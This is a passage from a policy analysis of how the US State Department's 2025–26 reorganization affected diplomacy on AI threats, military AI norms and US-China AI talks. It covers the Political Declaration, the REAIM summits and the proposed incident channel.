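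| Escalation between rivals | One side misreads an AI-assisted move as preparation for war and strikes first | ACN works on unintentional escalation, without mention of AI |

ET can still work on the other three despite the omissions. "AI-related threats to national security" is broad enough to include an accident or a loss of control, and DiNanno called the bureau's remit "unbounded in terms of domain". Good security also prevents some accidents, because a system that resists tampering is less likely to fail when someone feeds it false data. But officials with limited time tend to work on what their superiors list, and DiNanno's list focused on adversaries.

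Accidents and loss of control also call for different diplomacy than deliberate misuse does. Threatening penalties may deter a government from misusing AI, but it cannot prevent a malfunction and may even discourage a government from admitting one. A country whose system has failed needs a reason to warn others quickly, and it will hesitate if the American office receiving the warning exists mainly to punish misuse.

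Escalation is the most serious gap because the department works on it in a different bureau. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Computer Weekly that AI was shortening military decisions from days to minutes. If he is right, leaders have less time to discover that an apparent attack was a mistake. Under the 2025 plan, the AI specialists are in ET, the officials who try to prevent escalation are in ACN, and the communications center that could carry a warning is in INR. DiNanno can bring ET and ACN together because he supervises both, but he does not supervise INR.

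He cited no completed work on AI in his testimony. His one concrete example of an ET achievement was an inspection of Zhongshan, a Chinese research station in Antarctica, the first by the United States since 2012. The Antarctic Treaty bans military activity on the continent and lets its parties inspect each other's stations. The inspection is evidence that ET, and not only ACN, can organize verification. But no agreement gives inspectors a similar right to examine another country's AI systems, and they could learn little about a model by looking at the building that houses it.

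### DiNanno's claim about the old department

DiNanno said ET was necessary because the department previously "did not anticipate or respond to how adversaries could weaponize technological changes". He is wrong about anticipation, and his own career is evidence against the claim. From 2018 to 2021 he was a deputy assistant secretary in the arms control bureau, responsible for defense policy, outreach and "emerging threats", according to ExecutiveGov.

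The first Trump administration also approved a bureau much like ET. The U.S. State Department's *Secretary Pompeo Approves New Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies Bureau* (2021) announced on 7 January 2021 that the bureau would lead diplomacy on securing cyberspace and critical technologies. Its head would have reported to the same under secretary as ET's does now. One of its aims was "reducing the likelihood of cyber conflict", which is closer to risk reduction between rivals than anything DiNanno said about ET's work on cyberspace or AI.

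Later offices had similar responsibilities. The U.S. State Department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2024) described S/TECH as the department's focal point for "strategic competition" in critical and emerging technologies. S/TECH led planning for technology diplomacy in support of national security, and its mission statement named AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The arms control bureau was already working on military AI.

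The U.S. Digital Corps, a government fellowship program that places technologists in federal agencies, described a project at the department in *Evaluating Emerging Technologies and Global Cyber Posture at the Department of State* (2024), citing both the power and the danger of new technologies such as large language models. The project is a smaller piece of evidence that people at the department were thinking about the subject, but it doesn't show that they had a plan for it.

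The claim that the department did not respond is harder to judge. Mission statements record what an office was supposed to do, and S/TECH's was mainly about keeping America's competitive advantage rather than stopping adversaries. CDP did respond to cyberattacks, as Fick's complaints to Chinese officials show, but no single bureau handled hostile uses of cyberspace, space, AI and undersea infrastructure together. DiNanno could fairly have said that the old department had scattered this work among offices with different priorities, but saying that it had not seen the threats coming exaggerates ET's originality.

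### The case for a bureau

The best argument for ET is that it gives AI threats a permanent place among the department's security bureaus. S/TECH lacked that permanence, and its few specialists had to coordinate work that belonged to other offices. A bureau normally has its own budget request, career positions and a regular role in approving policy papers. Officers can expect it to outlast their assignments, so they can more easily make AI part of their careers.

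ET's place in the department may help too. Krell said that putting it under the arms control under secretary makes cyber, AI and space part of the same strategic discussion as conventional and nuclear weapons, which he called "the right instinct". If China proposed limits on AI in nuclear command systems, for instance, the AI and nuclear specialists would report to the same under secretary. Before the reorganization, S/TECH's experts and the arms control bureau had no common superior below the secretary.

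Representative Keith Self introduced the bill that would write ET into law. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Europe Subcommittee Chairman Self Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, he said the new structure had brought "new alignment" to the T family and was a step toward greater efficiency.

ET's permanence is not yet assured, because it has no statute like CDP's to protect it. A new administration could replace it, as happened with the bureau that Pompeo approved in January 2021. President Biden took office 13 days later, and his administration built CDP instead.

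ET also lacks the direct access to the secretary that S/TECH had. To raise an AI problem with the secretary, Vu has to go through DiNanno, who oversees four other bureaus. In exchange, ET's staff have an under secretary whose main business is security. Whether this is a good trade probably depends on whether DiNanno has time for AI.

Krell's support was also conditional. He thought ET would need enough resources and would have to work faster than the State Department usually does. He also considered the name outdated, since many of these threats had already emerged. Small doubted that diplomats could offer much technical help. He advised companies to keep working with the government's cybersecurity agency, but also to tell ET's Office of Disruptive Technology early whether proposed AI rules were feasible. This advice is sensible because the office may have few engineers of its own.

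### Overlap with CDP

The most common criticism of ET is that it does work that CDP also claims as its own. Within a week of the launch, Inside Cybersecurity's *State Dept.'s new Bureau of Emerging Threats may conflict with existing structure* (2026) reported this concern from a former cyber diplomat.

Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, raised the problem in a written question to Adam Cassady, then the nominee to lead CDP. Her question appears in the committee's *Nominations* (2026), the record of his April hearing. She observed that ET had absorbed much of CDP's talent in cybersecurity and emerging technology. Yet the duties Congress gave CDP's ambassador include representing the secretary in efforts "to deter and counter cyber adversaries".

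Three weeks earlier, DiNanno had claimed almost exactly that work for ET, saying that ET leads on national security threats in cyberspace "alongside" CDP. Cassady promised that CDP would follow its mandate from Congress but did not say what would happen when the two bureaus disagreed. CDP has the stronger legal claim to lead, but ET has more of the specialists.

The law does not settle who leads on AI. Cassady wrote that the reorganization had given CDP the lead on critical and emerging technologies. DiNanno had said that ET leads on AI threats. Both statements can be true if CDP handles AI as a technology and ET handles its misuse, though the two are often hard to separate.

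ET and CDP are most likely to conflict over standards. DiNanno wants ET to make American AI security the world's standard. But according to Cassady's answers, CDP is the bureau that works to strengthen American representation in the International Telecommunication Union and other standards bodies. It also trains partner governments to take part in these bodies and coordinates with the American National Standards Institute, which represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization. ET would therefore need CDP's contacts to achieve one of the two AI goals DiNanno gave it.

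Responsibilities for undersea infrastructure also overlap. DiNanno assigned the protection of cables and pipelines to ET, but Senator Risch told Cassady that the security of undersea infrastructure would be part of his job, and CDP's ambassador already had the power to approve undersea cables.

Cassady gave the opposite assessment of the reorganization, telling Risch that moving science and technology policy into CDP had increased collaboration and "reduced overlap". This is plausible for the offices that merged into CDP, including S/TECH, but it does not address Shaheen's point about the staff who went to ET.

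Some overlap is tolerable. Two bureaus can share a subject if they agree in writing on who leads on what, and a second opinion sometimes catches a mistake.

### A constructed example: an ally proposes a testing standard

Suppose a European member of NATO proposes to the United States that both countries test military AI in the same way before using it. Each country would run its target-recognition software on an agreed set of images, including scenes with bad weather and decoys, and tell the other how often the software failed. The Defense Department would judge much of the technical detail. The State Department would have to decide whether to negotiate, which other countries to invite, and how each side could check the other's results.

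In mid-2024 the embassy would have sent the proposal to the European bureau and to ADS, the arms control bureau. ADS would have led, because its Office of Emerging Security Challenges handled military AI. That office could have asked the bureau's verification specialists how to check the results. S/TECH would have considered whether the idea fit the department's AI strategy, and CDP would have advised on standards bodies.

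In spring 2026 the proposal would probably have gone to ET's Office of Disruptive Technology. ET would have needed ACN's advice on verification. CDP would have contributed on standards and wider AI policy, since it had taken over S/TECH's subjects.

| | Mid-2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead on military AI | ADS | ET |
| Verification advice | ADS | ACN |
| Wider AI policy | S/TECH | CDP |
| Technical standards | CDP | CDP |
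| Head of the lead bureau | Confirmed assistant secretary | Senior bureau official |
| Where a dispute among all the offices could end | The secretary | A deputy secretary |

The new arrangement has one clear advantage, which is that fewer disputes need to go above an under secretary. In 2024 the three offices reported separately to an under secretary, a deputy secretary and the secretary, so a serious disagreement could have gone to the secretary. In 2026 DiNanno could have settled any dispute between ET and ACN. Only a dispute with CDP would have had to go higher, because CDP reports to a different under secretary, Jacob Helberg, whom AFSA lists for economic growth.

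The ally would have lost some continuity. In 2024 Stewart still led ADS and S/TECH still had its civil servants, but by 2026 the ally would have been dealing with a new bureau and a CDP office that was still hiring.

ET's stated priorities might also have changed the answer. The proposal is mainly about preventing accidents, which DiNanno did not list as a priority, and it calls for a standard that two governments write together. An official told to promote American AI security as the gold standard has a reason to invite the ally to adopt an American test instead. That might be quicker, and a good American test would still prevent accidents. But the ally would have less reason to trust a test it had not helped design, and other countries might see the test as a condition for buying American equipment.

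CDP could have complicated the conversation further. When Senator David McCormick asked Cassady about the European Union's AI Act, Cassady promised to press the EU to avoid "excessive regulations" that hurt American companies. The act exempts military systems, so the department could consistently oppose it while supporting a military testing standard. Even so, the ally might have heard CDP argue for fewer rules on AI while another American bureau asked it to adopt an American standard, and it could reasonably have asked which bureau spoke for the secretary.

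## The declaration on military use of AI before and after the reorganization

The State Department had already begun a real version of the testing project in that example. In March 2024 the United States and Bahrain agreed to lead a group of governments working on how to test military AI, as part of the Political Declaration, the non-binding American text on military AI. The declaration was the arms control bureau's main product on AI, so what happened to it is a good indication of whether this kind of diplomacy survived the reorganization. The United States has not publicly withdrawn from it, but there is no public sign that the declaration's members have met since January 2025, and American policy has turned against some of the ideas behind it.

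### What the declaration asks of states

Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary for arms control, launched the declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, according to The Star's *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). She was speaking at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands started the summit series, which admits companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. The declaration was a separate American initiative that only governments could join.

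The declaration's final text dates from November 2023. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints it with a commentary. Steene and Jenks both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene had helped develop the declaration. The first of its ten measures tells states to ensure that their armed forces adopt the rest. Three working groups later took up the other nine (Breaking Defense, *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 2024).

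| Working group | Leaders | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses; rigorous testing; safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch a system off |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Trained personnel; documentation that can be audited; appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews; supervision by senior officials; less unintended bias |

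The measures apply to much more than weapons. They also cover software that advises commanders, sorts intelligence or runs a payroll.

Endorsing states promise to keep talking to each other, to recruit other countries and to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. Each state judges its own compliance. According to Steene and Jenks, the measure on documentation requires only that a country's own defense staff can audit its systems. The declaration could prevent accidents by improving how armed forces test AI, but it gives rivals no way to check whether those forces have improved their testing.

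The February 2023 version included a provision on keeping AI out of the use of nuclear weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, but the November text does not. Dropping the provision may have made the declaration easier to endorse, but it removed the clause that dealt with the worst possible accident.

On the day of the launch, the Arms Control Association called the first version of the declaration a positive signal but an inadequate response to autonomous weapons and the wider military use of AI (*U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate*, 2023).

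### How the arms control bureau ran it

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Later that month, as the bureau took its new name, the State Department put the number at 47 (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). It had reached 54 by the first plenary meeting, which the department hosted on 19 and 20 March 2024 for 161 people from 60 countries (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). Fourteen of the 60 countries were observers that had not endorsed the declaration, so eight of the 54 endorsing states did not attend.

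Mallory Stewart, the head of ADS, opened the plenary, and Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, closed it. Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon, including a presentation of its online toolkit for officials who manage AI projects. Stewart called the Pentagon's experience "invaluable". Because the State Department brought the governments together and the Pentagon supplied most of the technical knowledge, layoffs at the State Department would have damaged the project's organization much more than its technical work.

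Mortelmans told Breaking Defense that both departments considered it important that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The working groups were to spend about a year on the details before a second plenary in 2025, at a location not yet chosen. The declaration had no permanent staff to organize meetings if officials in Washington stopped doing so.

### The record since January 2025

There appears to be no public record of a second plenary, or of any working-group meeting or new endorsement since January 2025. The clearest statement about what happened is in Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, from early February 2026, which says the process "stopped" with the change of administration in 2025. It does not cite a decision or name an official who made one.

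Two other accounts are consistent with this. Later that month, Horowitz and Kahn suggested in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that REAIM could absorb some of the training and assistance "previously done" under the declaration. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute review of military AI diplomacy in 2025, mentions the declaration only as one of several initiatives listed in a UN report and describes no meeting of its members.

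The department may have continued the project despite this silence. Stewart had valued the declaration partly because governments could talk privately, so a working group might have met without outsiders knowing. Outsiders would be much more likely to learn of a plenary, since American officials described the first one to a reporter within days.

The status of the official web page is also uncertain. In April 2026, nine months after the merger, a student research paper (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*) cited the declaration at a State Department web address that still contained ADS's full name. The citation has no access date, so it does not show that the page was still online or being updated.

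The US government has not said publicly which office is now responsible for the declaration, so a country that wanted to endorse it today would have to ask its American contacts where to write. The most likely office is ET, the new emerging threats bureau, because it took over ADS's work on military AI.

### The REAIM summit in A Coruña

REAIM continued without American leadership. Its third summit, planned for September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed the final text, *Pathways to Action*, but the United States and China did not, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* in The Straits Times. Horowitz and Kahn reported that both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to the 2024 summit in South Korea.

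| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | *Call to Action* | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | *Blueprint for Action* | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | *Pathways to Action* | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean research institute. A Reuters report in The Straits Times says China endorsed neither earlier text, but it treats the two summits as if they had produced a single document. The number for A Coruña comes from counting the names in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It is higher than the 35 that news reports still usually give because ten more states joined after the summit.

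The 20 principles in *Pathways to Action* include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing, and training for personnel. They resemble the principles in the declaration the United States had written three years earlier. The American delegation therefore turned down commitments that its government had once asked other countries to make. The refusal is hard to blame on a shortage of experts, since the United States had already worked out its position on most of these commitments.

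Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable because the new text was more concrete than the earlier ones.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports one explanation for the American refusal. Jin Liang of Beijing Daily argued that Washington wanted to keep its lead in military AI and preferred to write rules only with its allies. Jin had no inside knowledge of the decision. The claim about allies also fits 2023 better than 2026, because the United States wrote the Political Declaration largely with allies but appears to have let it lapse.

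American officials reaffirmed the 2023 declaration around the time of the summit, according to a secondhand claim. No published American statement seems to confirm this, and neither the Reuters report nor Horowitz and Kahn's account mentions it. If the claim is true, the United States still considers itself an endorsing state, which is consistent with everything else known about the declaration. A reaffirmation would not mean that the meetings had resumed.

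### Did the project stop for lack of staff?

One explanation is that the department lost the people who ran the declaration. An official has to write the agenda for meetings, persuade other governments to attend, and agree on the American position with the Pentagon. In ADS, one small office did this work and also covered several other subjects, so losing two or three people could have ended it.

The layoffs seem to have come too late to explain why the process stopped. They took place in July 2025, about six months after Just Security says it stopped. If they were the cause, preparations for the second plenary should have continued through the spring, but there is no sign that they did.

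This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The plenary was due in 2025 but had no announced date, so its absence became clear only at the end of the year, after the layoffs. The hiring freeze of January 2025 and early departures could also have weakened the office before July. And the department had no confirmed under secretary for arms control until DiNanno arrived in October, so for most of the year the project may have had nobody senior enough to defend it.

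American diplomats' conduct elsewhere is a better reason to doubt this explanation. Governments have negotiated for years in Geneva over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In September 2025, two months after the layoffs, American delegates were still arguing over the wording of the negotiating text. According to Bruun and colleagues, they even gave initial support to a compromise on which weapons the text should cover, based on a Red Cross suggestion.

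*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarized a Washington Post article about the last day of the September 2026 session of those talks. According to the article, the United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations. It also reported that the two countries removed requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably, and that a person review targets an AI system has identified before an attack.

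Xinhua has an interest in embarrassing Washington, but the Post's article relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. If the article is accurate, the US government could still find plenty of staff for a negotiation on military AI when it wanted to change the result. Some of the ten may have come from the Pentagon, and lawyers who edit a text are different people from diplomats who build support for one. But calling a working-group meeting would have taken far fewer than ten people.

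### Did the policy change?

The evidence of a change in policy is stronger, especially from the second half of 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in the same month as the layoffs, said that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulations, as Grantland and colleagues note. In October the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting the previous year's version. It said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

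The resolution did much less than that. Its main practical effect was to arrange three days of informal talks. The General Assembly adopted it in December by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi opposed. The United States also voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons that month, after voting for one in 2024. Staff losses cannot explain these votes, because voting against a resolution takes as many diplomats as voting for it.

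The Pentagon also changed direction, publishing an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that calls for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and allows the military "any lawful use" of AI.

This standard does not formally contradict the Political Declaration, which created no new legal duties. But nearly everything useful in the declaration goes beyond the law. A military can lawfully use a system it has tested poorly, or one whose operators do not know its limits, and the declaration was meant to prevent this. The strategy also affects the declaration more directly than the UN votes do, because the Pentagon had supplied much of the project's content. An American diplomat who tried to revive the assurance group in 2026 would have found it harder to present the Pentagon as a model.

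Later decisions support the same conclusion. The United States did not attend the June 2026 talks arranged under the UN resolution, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the government sent a White House science adviser to another international meeting on AI governance that summer, which suggests that it missed the UN talks by choice rather than for lack of staff. In November the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, and governments agreed only to keep working toward an accord by 2028, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

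Most of the evidence for this explanation dates from after the declaration's process seems to have stopped. A strategy from January 2026 cannot have caused a halt in early 2025, although the administration may already have held the views it later published.

The other weakness is that the administration's main objection at the UN does not apply to the declaration, which was voluntary, written by the United States and not controlled by any UN body. A government that feared centralized rules had good reason to keep it as an alternative. Opposition to the UN therefore cannot explain why the meetings stopped, unless the administration also disliked the declaration's content or its association with President Biden.

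The administration does not reject every limit on military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that decisions about military AI should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is hard to reconcile with the reported removal of human review from the Geneva text two months earlier. Perhaps the administration accepts the principle in a general statement between two leaders but not in a text that could later become law.

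The United States probably stopped running the declaration because its policy or priorities changed, but the loss of staff probably matters more for whether it could start again. The same administration that lost interest in this diplomacy chose which positions to abolish, and it had little reason to protect people whose project it did not intend to continue.

### Evidence that would tell the two apart

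Officials in Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal, which led the other working groups, could probably settle most of this, because they know when they last heard from American officials about the declaration and what reason they were given. If the department told them in early 2025 that it was reviewing or suspending the process, policy was the cause, but if American officials kept planning the second plenary until July and then stopped answering, the cause was the layoffs.

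The department's records would also help. A budget or travel request for a 2025 plenary would show that someone still intended to hold one, and a written instruction to cancel it would show who made that decision. Congress could also ask what happened to the people who organized the 2024 meeting. If they moved to ET and have worked on other subjects since, the department had the staff but assigned them other work.

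The declaration's measure on senior supervision resembles a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and before use. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days, according to Tan, but the new version had not appeared by late September. If the new version keeps the reviews, the United States will still be doing part of what it asked of other countries in 2023, and the dispute will be mostly about diplomacy. Dropping them would mean that the government had abandoned some of the declaration's substance as well as its meetings.

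The most practical test may be whether ET invites the endorsing states to a meeting in the next year or two. It can do so without a new treaty or an act of Congress. If ET fills its positions and still does not invite them, a lack of staff will no longer plausibly explain why it has not.

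## Who leads the AI talks with China

China never endorsed the Political Declaration, so American officials have had to discuss AI with Beijing in separate talks. The State Department and the White House led those talks together in 2024. The Treasury Department has led them in 2026, and outsiders can see little of the State Department's role.

### Geneva and Lima in 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Seth Center, the acting envoy who headed S/TECH, and Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, led the American delegation. China sent officials from its foreign ministry and from its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission.

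The agenda was the risks of advanced AI and how each government was managing them. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their restrictions on technology exports. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to the restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

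On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), places this agreement after the Geneva talks, but that order does not show that the talks led to it. The arms control bureau had also worked on the idea. In May 2024 Paul Dean, one of Mallory Stewart's deputies at ADS, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made.

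The Lima statement was one sentence long, and neither country could check whether the other was keeping to it. It was still the clearest understanding on military AI that the two governments had reached, because it covered one specific decision and the White House put it in writing.

### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

The second Trump administration had held no official AI talks with China before the subject came up at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the discussions for the American side. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two governments planned a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. The immediate worry was Mythos, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious flaws in widely used software. According to Lawder,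 Treasury was already helping the 11 largest American banks patch the vulnerabilities.

Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. In July, four people told Reuters that he would lead the American side, and one source said China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. By early September, the United States had suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. It also wanted to complain that Chinese companies were training models on the output of American models.

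The talks eventually became part of a trade negotiation. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, arranged to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to discuss AI, tariffs, rare-earth magnets and fentanyl chemicals (The Korea Times' *US Treasury's Bessent to discuss AI, rare earths with China's He* (2026)). Bessent proposed there a way for the two countries to notify each other about AI safety (The News International's *US-China AI talks* (2026)).

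Trump and Xi held their summit in Washington four days later. Their governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
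|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | State Department (S/TECH) and National Security Council | Treasury, with the trade representative | President Trump, with Bessent in the delegation |
| Chinese lead | Foreign ministry | Vice Premier He | President Xi |
| Setting | Separate talks on AI | Trade talks | Sidelines of a regional economic summit |
| Result | No text | A proposal on notifications, which the leaders took up days later | A spoken understanding on military AI |

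Press accounts of the two 2026 meetings name the principals but not everyone who attended, so officials from the State or Commerce departments may also have taken part. One source told Reuters in early September that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might join the AI talks.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described a direct channel for either government to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models.

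VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would count or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention model testing either.

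Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

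The understanding covers more than the Lima statement did, but it is much less precise. In the remarks Lawder and Chiacu reported, Bessent first applied it to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. He also said humans must be involved, which is a weaker requirement than control, because an officer who approves a list of targets without having time to read it is still involved.

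Neither government put the understanding in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said nobody had yet worked out enough concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or widen a war. Officials could usefully develop those scenarios before the next summit, and would need people who know both AI and military crises to do it.

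Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the September agreement called for another exchange by November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. They may have counted the leaders' meeting as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

### The State Department's visible part

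Secretary Marco Rubio spoke with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, on 11 November, the day after Bessent's speech. China had asked for the call, which was partly about Trump's coming visit. The State Department said they discussed the leaders' talks on peace and denuclearization, while China's account stressed continuity and managing differences. Neither account mentions AI, as reported by VOA. The two men could still have discussed it, since short public summaries leave a lot out. But if Rubio had been responsible for AI, he would probably have mentioned it a week before the leaders were due to take it up.

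The published reports also don't mention any role for ET or ACN. The State Department did not respond when Reuters asked about the talks in July and again in September. Its silence proves little about whether it is involved, because the White House and several Chinese ministries did not comment in July either.

The department's most visible action on AI that autumn was an October cable telling staff to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The cable covered emails, speeches, websites and official titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed in September to change the term.

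China's foreign ministry calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The difference matters little for a meeting, but it could cause confusion in an incident channel. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and the models that have caused incidents so far do not meet that description. A Chinese official who reads that an American "SI" system has caused an incident needs to know whether the message concerns an ordinary software agent. The two governments could solve this by agreeing on a short glossary, which is a normal task for a foreign ministry.

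### Why Treasury leads

The State Department's cuts are one possible explanation. S/TECH, whose head, Seth Center, had jointly led the Geneva delegation, closed ten months before the Beijing summit. That left nobody in Center's old job to argue for a place in the talks. When Reuters' sources named Bessent in July 2026, the Senate had not yet confirmed a new ambassador to lead CDP, and ET had only an acting head.

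But the State Department did have other people who could have led the talks. DiNanno oversees both ET and ACN, and Vu, the head of ET, knew Beijing from running the embassy there. The president could also have appointed a new technology envoy at short notice. The National Security Council, which supplied the other leader at Geneva, does not lead the talks either. The administration cut the council's staff heavily in May 2025, so thin staffing may partly explain why neither the department nor the council leads, but the choice of a cabinet secretary suggests another reason.

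Bessent's working channel to Beijing and the president's confidence in him best explain why Treasury got the job, though no official has publicly given a reason. Bessent had already been negotiating trade with He Lifeng, whom The Indian Express describes as his counterpart in protocol. After the New York meeting, he said the two sides had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). The dialogue began at Trump's direction, according to a summary of Bessent's speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

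It also fits the older habit, which Schwartz and Wier described, of giving major negotiations to envoys outside T. Even the Geneva talks followed that pattern, since S/TECH was never part of T. The change in 2026 was bigger because the lead role moved out of the State Department altogether, but arms control specialists were already used to others leading major negotiations.

Putting AI into the trade channel gave it a regular place on the leaders' agenda but also exposed the talks to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The tariff truce now runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding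 on military AI. That is hard to ensure when the same few people negotiate both trade and AI, and the next Treasury secretary may not get on with He.

The State Department could still be doing much of the preparation privately. Somebody has to draft proposals, brief the principals and follow up with Beijing, and the department has an embassy there. China's foreign ministry speaks publicly for the dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance. He probably has some American counterpart.

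The one detailed report on the preparations, however, suggests that State had a smaller role. Reuters' source said that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial AI dialogue with China, had been sounding out Chinese officials on American proposals. Governments often use private go-betweens, so Mundie's work does not mean that diplomats were idle. But S/TECH and the China specialists would normally have been the ones to find out in advance what China might accept. State may therefore have prepared for the talks, and probably did some of the work, but there is no public evidence that its AI specialists did it.

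### What an incident channel needs

Several things would have to happen before the United States could warn Beijing about an AI incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told VOA that the two countries would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic damage. His example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. Suppose an American company's AI agent did this to a hospital in China. The company would have to notice and tell the US government. Officials would have to find out what the agent had done and whether it had stopped, and then decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Only then could they send a warning, and Chinese officials would have to believe it.

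Several parts of this process do not exist. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. Trump's June order on AI created only a voluntary framework for cybersecurity reviews before a model's release, which would not require a company to report an accident afterwards.

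The skills needed for these jobs are spread across the government. The last column of this table shows who could do each job. It is an inference from what the agencies already do, because the administration has not announced any assignments.

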